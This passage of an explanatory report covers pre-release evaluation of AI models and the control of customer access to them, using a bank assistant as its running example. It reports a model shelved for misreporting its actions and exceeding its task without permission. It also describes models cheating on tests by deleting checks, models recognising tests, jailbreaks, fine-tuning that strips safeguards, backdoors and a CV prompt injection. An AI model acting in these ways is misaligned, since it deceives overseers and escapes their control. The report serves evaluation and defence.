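Test results affect a release only if somebody has decided what to do with them. The bank's gate for a new version of the assistant might include these criteria, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Criterion | Evidence | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Fees are correct | 300 fee questions drawn at random from customers' questions | Any wrong amount |
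| Nothing important gets worse | 500 past cases, five runs each, for the old and new versions | Any clear decline on lost cards or fraud |
| Safeguards hold | Two weeks of attempts by testers who did not build the assistant | Any action on another customer's account |
| The tests cover this release | Versions of the model, prompt, documents and tools used in the tests | Any difference from what will go live |

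The bank should set the criteria before testing. Otherwise, a team that has promised a launch date can easily persuade itself that a score of 97% is good enough, even if it would have required more beforehand. Researchers in other fields use preregistration to prevent this, writing down their methods and objectives before collecting data. The International Network considers preregistration best practice for AI evaluation too, including approval of a draft report before testers start work on the model.

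The evidence has to match the planned use. The Princeton University researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help an employee who checks its work, but not to act alone. They also recommend reporting the severity of failures, since averaging gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted database. For the bank, freezing the wrong customer's account should count for more than a hundred clumsy sentences.

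One named person who has the power to refuse release and is not responsible for meeting the launch date should make the release decision. If a test result is missing, that person should treat the criterion as failed. Otherwise a team could get approval by skipping a test it expects to fail.

The bank will sometimes have a good reason to release a version that misses a criterion, such as when the version fixes a serious security flaw but does slightly worse on old questions. The decision-maker should then record which criterion it missed and by how much, the reason for accepting the risk, any temporary protection, and an end date so that the exception doesn't become the new standard.

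When a test blocks a release, the team will repair the faults it exposed and run the same questions again. After several rounds, the assistant may pass because the team has fitted it to those questions. The bank should keep some unused questions for the final test and replace them once the team has seen them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Pre-release evaluation appears to have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission.

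Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users about its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less likely than the old one to stop before finishing a task. A single score for task completion would have favored release, which is a good reason to give each important behavior its own criterion.

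The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the two evaluations. The three accounts also omit the scores, the size of the decline and the threshold. They do not make clear who had the final say or whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a written criterion blocked the model or managers weighed the results and decided against it. Either way, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the next month. Like any check before public release, this one gave no protection during internal use.

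### What zero failures can show

Suppose testers send a supplier's model 1,000 requests for scam letters and it refuses every one. If the tests are independent and the model has a probability p of complying with each request, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For other numbers of tests with no failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

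A supplier that finds no failures in 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day if it receives 10 million similar requests daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the supplier would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The same calculation gives the bank a more useful result for fees. No errors on 300 randomly chosen questions would put the error rate below about 1%. Five errors on 500 questions would give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. If the bank requires an error rate below 1% for release, it should compare that upper limit with the 1% threshold, or some versions will pass by luck.

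The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the 1,000 requests are 100 ideas with ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings of an idea alike, the testers have only 100 independent results and the limit rises to about 3%. NIST's AI 800-3 publication estimates such uncertainty with generalized linear mixed models, which can separate several sources of variation. When applied to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method in many cases gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods.

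### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People can't read millions of replies, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it doesn't flag.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of the assistant's replies. The flagged share combines the harmful replies that it caught with its false alarms:

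flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The true rate here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 353 are harmful. The judge flags 318 of those and 482 harmless replies, for a total of 800, so a team that reported 8% would be reporting more than double the true rate.

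The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, the true rate of harmful replies would be 5.7%, and at 93% it would be 1.2%. Suppose the bank estimated the 95% specificity by having staff label 200 harmless replies, of which the judge flagged 10. With a sample of that size, the real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. If sensitivity is held at 90%, the true rate of harmful replies could then be anywhere from zero to about 7%. The bank needs more labelled replies before it can decide whether the assistant passes a 5% limit.

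The International Network recommends checking a judge against human decisions on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges and combining their scores with human labels through prediction-powered inference. Where a program can check the answer, as with a fee, the bank should use it instead of a judge to avoid the judge's errors.

### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures wastes information, because a request the model almost answered counts the same as one it would never answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to predict failures in deployments much larger than the tests. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, though a single trial would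 almost certainly end in a refusal.

Their method works like this:

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among n requests, where n is the expected size of the deployment, and convert it back into a probability.

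The fitted line is log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, where Q(n) is the score that one request in n reaches, and a and b are estimated from the ten observed points. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under this theory, the highest values from many distributions tend toward one of three shapes, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three.

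In a hypothetical example, the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of requests grows tenfold. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

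Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

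Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues could compute directly from the model's word probabilities, but real users could get the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

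They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. For requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, no single request would look dangerous in a test, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution and that users don't change their requests in response to the model's answers. It also fits a line to only ten points, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while going from 1,000 tests to 10 million requests is a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further but have not checked it at that scale. A tenfold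 error could mean the difference between 3,000 and 30,000 failures a day. A developer can reasonably use the forecast to decide where to test more, but a low forecast does not prove that the model is safe.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model on a random sample of requests is a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker, who reads each refusal and changes the next request. An attacker may also succeed by repeating the same request. If a request works once in 1,000 attempts on average, sending it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Tests that send each request only once will usually miss this weakness.

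For safeguard evaluations, the bank should therefore let testers adapt, retry and combine methods, and should record how much time and skill they needed. A result such as "two experienced testers failed to bypass the safeguards in 80 hours" is more informative than a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests, though it doesn't rule out a better attack. Jones and colleagues point out that an automated search for harmful requests can miss a weakness by searching in the wrong place, or find one so rare that no user would encounter it.

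### Faulty questions, leaked answers and cheating

A model can fail a test because the test is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe its findings. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. The share may be lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have faults.

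Faulty answer keys especially distort tests of whether a model knows its own limits. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better on self-assessment.

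Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look better than it is because test questions or answers have entered its training data. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had already been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. One defence is to keep questions secret, as Scale AI did with DualChem. NIST has started a program that tests image-and-text models on hidden data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The bank can write private questions from its own customers' cases, but it sends them to the supplier whenever it runs the test, so its contract should forbid the supplier to train on them.

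Models can also cheat during a test by searching for the answers online, deleting a check they would fail, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network recommends cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it and using a language model to search the transcripts for cheating. People should also check a sample of that model's findings, since it can make the same kinds of mistakes as other automated judges.

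A less obvious fault is testing a model that differs from the one customers will use. Providers may run a model of the same name with more compression or a shorter input limit. The bank should test with the provider and settings it will use after release.

### Models that recognize tests

Some models behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested. In an obviously artificial scenario, an agent might therefore ask permission for an action that it would take without asking in real use. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not correct this, because they would all contain the same clue.

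Testers can look for passages where a model writes that it may be under evaluation. The International Network recommends reporting these passages with the results, but warns that a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. How to measure this is an open problem. For now, a test that finds no problems in a model's behaviour is weaker evidence than one that finds no errors in arithmetic or fees.

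The bank can reduce the clues by copying the length, spelling mistakes and changes of subject in real conversations. It can also release a new version to a small number of customers first and compare its behaviour there with the test results. A large difference would show that the tests had missed something, but not whether the model had recognized them as tests or the questions were unrealistic.

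### NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary guidance written mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI. CAISI released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's guidance still cited that draft in July.

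NIST's draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure and whether a benchmark measures it directly or only measures something related. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and claim no more than the benchmark covers. The draft treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially important decision because of the risk of contamination.

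According to NIST, benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to verify, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people. The draft is therefore a good guide to testing the bank assistant's answers about fees and opening hours, but a weaker guide to testing its replies to a distressed customer. A benchmark also does not replace a safeguard evaluation by people who keep changing their attacks.

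The researchers at Princeton University approve of the draft's structure but think it gives too little attention to reliability. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they want repetition to be a basic requirement. They also want tests with reworded requests and simulated software failures. Their case is strong for agents, because a high average success rate doesn't help a customer whose card stays active after it is stolen. Single runs may be enough for a cheap first comparison of several models, provided that nobody bases a release decision on them.

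### The case for outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, the settings and which results to publish, and it profits if the model passes. An outside evaluator can use questions the developer has never seen and can report a bad result without giving up a product launch of its own. Government evaluators may also have knowledge a company lacks. According to Edwards, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings.

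Outside evaluators need access to an unreleased model, which creates another place from which someone could steal it or learn how it works. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential. The International Network expects many outside evaluators to lack money and staff, but does not say which checks they should drop first. A developer that controls access can limit what evaluators examine, as OpenAI did when it restricted the outside study of the July incident to one week.

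The developer and the outside evaluator should agree on terms before testing begins. The terms should let the evaluator choose its own tests, see full transcripts, test with safeguards both on and off, and publish unfavorable findings after removing dangerous details. The developer should still run its own tests, because it knows the model best and can start earlier.

The bank can't produce its own evidence of the rented model's capabilities, but an outside report can provide it. The bank should check that the outside evaluators tested the version it will use and reported whether the safeguards were on. It also needs someone outside the project team to test the finished assistant, because no evaluator of the base model has seen the bank's documents or tried to make the assistant freeze another customer's card.

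## Deciding who may use which capabilities

An employee on the bank's fraud team and a criminal may both ask a model how a fake login page captures passwords. Evaluation before release can measure how well the model answers, but the provider must still decide who may receive the answer. Customer access control covers that decision and the technical limits that enforce it.

### From invited testers to downloads

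A provider can open a model to outsiders in several ways, and it usually gives up some control with each wider form of access.

| Form of access | Who gets it | What the provider can see | What it can limit | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testing | A few named people or organizations | Nearly all use, often with direct contact | Tasks, dates, users and capabilities | All access, at once |
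| Vetted access | Applicants who pass a check | Requests and answers, tied to a verified identity | Purpose, users, networks and capabilities | One account or one capability |
| General use | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, tied to little more than a payment method | Capabilities, volume and forbidden uses | An account, though its owner may open another |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Customers who may change how the model behaves | The training examples as well as later use | Which models and data customers may use | The fine-tuned model |
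| Download of the weights | Anyone with a copy of the file | Nothing after the download | Only what training or a licence can restrict | Nothing in practice |

The order is approximate, since a provider may offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers. Downloading the weights differs most from the other forms of access, because all the others keep the model on machines the provider controls.

A provider may also see less than the table suggests. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests and answers. Others reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may restrict its more permissive models in such cases because it knows less about the user, the setting and the purpose.

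### Structured access

Most current programs use structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes it as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which lets people use the system without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. For example, a hosted service can let people use a model without giving them its weights, which they could otherwise inspect and share.

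Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. The first group, use controls, governs who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Some are part of the software, such as a filter on the model's answers, and others are procedures, such as vetting applicants. The second group, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from removing those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. A provider needs both groups because a filter doesn't restrict users who can remove it.

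An early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the company offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases individually. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could watch for violations, block an account or change the rules later.

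Before structured access, developers mostly discussed which information to publish or withhold. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information rarely works for a tool with both good and bad uses, because users end up with either too little to run it or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers, for instance, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could run the full chatbot only if they found replacement code online.

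One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the models. Shevlane replies that an open release gives each user the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. He also doubts that wide availability favours the weak, since an employee can't turn a worker surveillance system on the boss. These replies weaken the case for open release as a way to share power, but they do not justify leaving decisions about access to a company that profits from it. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

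### OpenAI's program for cyber defenders

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 and in April opened it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In August it reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the model completed a set of advanced requests under each kind of access. The requests included bypassing a login and chaining several flaws into one attack.

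| Access | Model | Safeguards | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusal training and filters around the model | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusal training, without the filters on cyber requests | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training that reduces refusals for approved work | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed the result, so on these requests the refusals came almost entirely from the model's training. To serve the Red tier, OpenAI had to train a different version of the model. The two versions differ more in how often they refuse than in skill. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a known browser flaw into a full attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialized model under the standard limit of 300 turns.

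The figures come from OpenAI's own test of hard cases, so they don't show how often the Blue tier blocks ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code. However, many defenders had run into high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. The company concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which put it at the Critical level of OpenAI's internal risk scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a plan to release the model to the public without its most advanced cyber capabilities. A small group of testers would get those capabilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access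 program, but that OpenAI declined to name its members.

Astra's safeguards also vary by account. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and monitoring covers more of the account's history. On the company's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and later investigation would have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

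In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorized research into software flaws. Only selected Daybreak Red customers received it at first, and API requests had to come from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Approved Red customers still face safeguards, including checks that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorized to do and limits on requests that could severely damage essential services.

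### Anthropic's two releases of one model

In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since June it has released the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the current pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

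A cyber request to Fable passes through these steps:

1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A second language model examines the flagged conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the request.
3. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers a blocked request in Fable's place.

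The third step means that a customer whose request is blocked still gets an answer, but only one as good as Opus 4.8 can give. The classifiers triggered throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company judges that Fable gives an attacker nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered. That conclusion fails if someone bypasses the classifiers, because Fable's weights still contain the full capability. Anthropic describes bypassing them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

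The boundary between the two forms depends on the task as well as the user. Anyone may ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship, because attackers often lack the source and defenders usually have it. The rule is sensible but imperfect, because the bank may run purchased software without having its source, and the safeguards would then block its security team from searching that software for flaws. OpenAI made a similar distinction in April, when it gave its most thoroughly vetted customers the ability to analyze compiled software.

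Anthropic also offers some of the capability of its stronger model, Mythos 5.1, without giving customers direct access to it. Claude Security, a product for all Claude Enterprise customers, uses the model to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers choose which code to scan but can't give the model arbitrary tasks, so a provider can offer a narrow product like this to many more defenders than it could vet for unrestricted use.

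In September, direct access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to certain US organizations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's verification program for life sciences already covered the model, and its verification program for cybersecurity was due to include it soon.

A provider can offer different tiers of access by putting different safeguards around one set of weights or by training separate versions of the model. With one set of weights, the provider can change a customer's tier without training anything, but a flaw in the classifiers may expose the strongest capability to the public. With separate versions, a public user who gets past the filters still has to overcome the model's own refusals, but the provider has a second, more permissive set of weights to protect from theft.

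### What vetting can establish

Vetting checks who applicants are, what organization they belong to and why they want access. OpenAI may ask about their organization's security work, the tasks they plan to do and the account they will use. Approval covers only systems the customer owns or has permission to test. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. The help page that set out these terms in June 2026 also banned resale and any use on behalf of outside customers.

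The bank's fraud team could apply under those terms, but not with the account that runs the assistant. OpenAI required a separate workspace for internal security work so reduced safeguards would never apply to a product used by the public. Without that rule, a customer of the bank might get an answer that OpenAI had approved only for the fraud team.

The less thorough a check is, the less it establishes about an applicant. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, a startup founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's license. After about two hours of work by the model, he found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but OpenAI would have had just as little information from the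 same photo about someone who meant to sell the flaw.

An identity check cannot establish what a person will do later. An honest researcher may change employers, run out of money or give in to a threat. The provider also cannot easily tell whether an approved tester has permission to attack a particular server. The model is a poor judge of this too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. The bank's security team could help by giving the provider a signed list of the systems it may test. Software can enforce that list more reliably than a model can judge a user's explanation.

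Vetting a person also doesn't prevent someone else from using that person's account. In early 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its AI services and reselling the access. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. The user must have this small device to log in, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Limiting access to approved networks adds another obstacle. Neither measure stops approved users from running requests for a friend, so vetting has to be combined with monitoring for misuse.

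### The case for tiered access

The argument for giving different customers different capabilities rests on three premises:

- The same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another.
- Providers can verify users at an acceptable cost.
- The people they refuse have no equivalent source of help.

In much of cybersecurity, whether a capability causes harm depends on who is asking for it. O'Shei (2026) even claims, in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that exploits it. Anthropic's results suggest that the two skills differ somewhat, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws about equally often but Mythos was better at turning them into attacks. Still, defenders often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, so a provider can't serve them by allowing only the search for flaws.

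The premise is weaker for requests with almost no legitimate use. Very few people need help to make a nerve agent, and wrongly approving one person could lead to many deaths. A provider can reasonably refuse such requests from everyone, or almost everyone. Even the fraud team, which may need to understand how a fake login page works, has no reason to send one to thousands of strangers.

**How strict verification should be.** Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that rejects 95% of attackers and 5% of defenders would admit five attackers and turn away 495 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 99% of attackers and 20% of defenders would admit one attacker and turn away 1,980 defenders. Which check is better depends on how much harm an attacker could do. Stopping four more attackers is worth refusing 1,485 more defenders if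 each attacker could shut down a hospital, but probably not if each could only write a slightly better scam letter. This is a good reason to have several tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous capabilities.

Small defenders are more likely to be turned away because they have fewer documents to show and nobody to handle the application. O'Shei points out that volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies depend on, without those companies' security budgets. When vetted customers run automated searches, these volunteers receive the results and have to make the repairs. Academic researchers have a related problem. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how access programs for researchers can avoid deepening existing inequalities, and recommends standard procedures for granting access.

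OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. When OpenAI reported critical flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it also sent the maintainers proposed fixes. Subsidies help people who qualify for access but can't pay for it. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money on subscriptions and usage to find several flaws, which suggests that price can exclude independent researchers even after they pass the identity check.

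Verified defenders do appear to get valuable help in return. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the response team for EU institutions reviewed 27 software projects with leading models, some of them accessed through Daybreak. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The result covers only the flaws that maintainers assessed, and OpenAI chose to report it while promoting its own program. Still, so few false reports would save small projects a great deal of work.

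The weakest premise of tiered access is that refused users cannot go elsewhere. Attackers can use open-weight models modified to remove refusals, and security professionals complained to Fernholz that they were at a disadvantage when their own tools refused. An attacker may also find another provider with easier checks. Tiered access therefore protects against misuse of a capability only while the restricted model is well ahead of the unrestricted ones.

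Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks, so the lag in their ability to exploit software flaws could be longer or shorter. A year of new releases may also have changed the lag. Three months is enough time for a vendor to fix a known flaw and release an update, but it is much less useful to a hospital that installs updates once a year.

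The argument for tiers is therefore convincing where they give defenders a temporary advantage they can act on, but less so where they are meant as a permanent barrier. A provider should periodically compare each restricted capability with the best open-weight model, and relax the restriction once it hinders only honest users. O'Shei's complaint about volunteers is also persuasive here, because a head start achieves little if it excludes the people who have to write the fixes.

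### Fine-tuning access

Customers can change a hosted model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, even though they never receive its weights. Shevlane proposed that customers make such changes without direct access to the model, with the developer vetting each one. Vetting is difficult because training examples that look harmless, or even are harmless, can still weaken the model's safeguards.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Honest customers can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models refuse fewer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. Refusals probably fell because such datasets contain many examples of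 helping and few of refusing, so the model learns to help more readily.

The models in that study are old, but inspecting training data can still fail to show what a model will learn from it. Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no German, yet they taught a model to answer in German. Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that an attacker could exploit this weakness. Their training data passed inspection, but the resulting version of GPT-4 acted on harmful requests 99% of the time when the requests were disguised.

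Providers can screen the training examples, add examples of refusal, and test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. None of these defences is sufficient alone. Tests, for example, will miss a backdoor if nobody knows its trigger.

Filters around the model are more dependable because fine-tuning doesn't alter them. They still check each request and answer, even if the model no longer refuses harmful requests. A provider can also limit fine-tuning of its strongest models to vetted customers and delete a fine-tuned version that causes trouble. All of these controls require the weights to stay on the provider's servers.

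Fine-tuning on several thousand helpful staff replies could unintentionally weaken the safeguards of the bank's assistant. The bank should run the same safeguard tests before and after fine-tuning and compare the results request by request. If the assistant now agrees to write in the name of the tax authority, the team can add examples of polite refusal and repeat the tests, or put the bank's preferred style in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning.

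### Open-weight release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it without the provider's servers. As after a theft, the developer can't monitor or recall the copies, or stop people from training the model not to refuse requests. A licence may forbid harmful use, but criminals have little reason to obey it. If a safeguard turns out to be weak after release, it stays weak in every copy already downloaded.

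Openness also has advantages. Researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model's internals without asking its developer, and several of the poisoning experiments relied on this. Smaller companies can compete with the largest developers by building on published weights. Customers also become less dependent on one supplier. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, no supplier could change the model overnight, raise its price or cut off access.

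Structured access can provide part of the research benefit of releasing a model without releasing it. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send an analysis tool to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the results. That would work for a study with a fixed plan. It is poorly suited to exploratory work, in which researchers use each result to choose the next experiment, and it lets the developer refuse a study that might embarrass it.

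In July 2024, after a review required by Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, judge it against set thresholds and be ready to act. The NTIA's test was marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. The test is still sound, but the result can change with every release, and the 2024 conclusion covered models far less capable than Astra or Mythos.

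When a developer publishes a model's weights, the important safeguards are those that survive alteration, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Early methods included adding weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, and scrambling the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane called such protection an uphill struggle, because users control the computer the model runs on. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that later protections that had appeared to resist fine-tuning could fail after small changes to the attack.

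A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier protections added after training had withstood. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

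The filtered models could still use dangerous facts they had not learned if those facts appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool. A determined attacker with good reference material could therefore recover some of the help that filtering had removed. The experiment also used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the leading models may be able to work out the missing facts from the remaining training data.

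Filtering training data will probably work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous pathogens and leave most of biology intact, but a model that writes good code has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in code. For such capabilities, developers have to rely more on deciding whether to publish the weights.

Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, it is safest to offer the model through a hosted service first. The developer can then see how people misuse it, and hire testers with the budget and skill of a serious attacker to fine-tune the weights. If the testers restore a dangerous capability in a week, the developer can keep the model available only through the hosted service and publish a weaker one.

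## Permissions for retrieval, tools and agents

A provider's access rules determine which capabilities the bank can rent. The bank, as system producer, then has to decide what its assistant may read and do for each customer, because only the bank knows who owns which account. Batzolis and colleagues find that existing lifecycle frameworks often leave control of agents' permissions implicit.

Suppose the bank now lets customers forward emails to the assistant, ask it questions about them, and use it to manage their payees, the people and companies they have saved to pay. Those emails may come from anyone, including criminals.

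### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get the recruiter's model to approve it. The recruiter, who is the model's user, has done nothing wrong.

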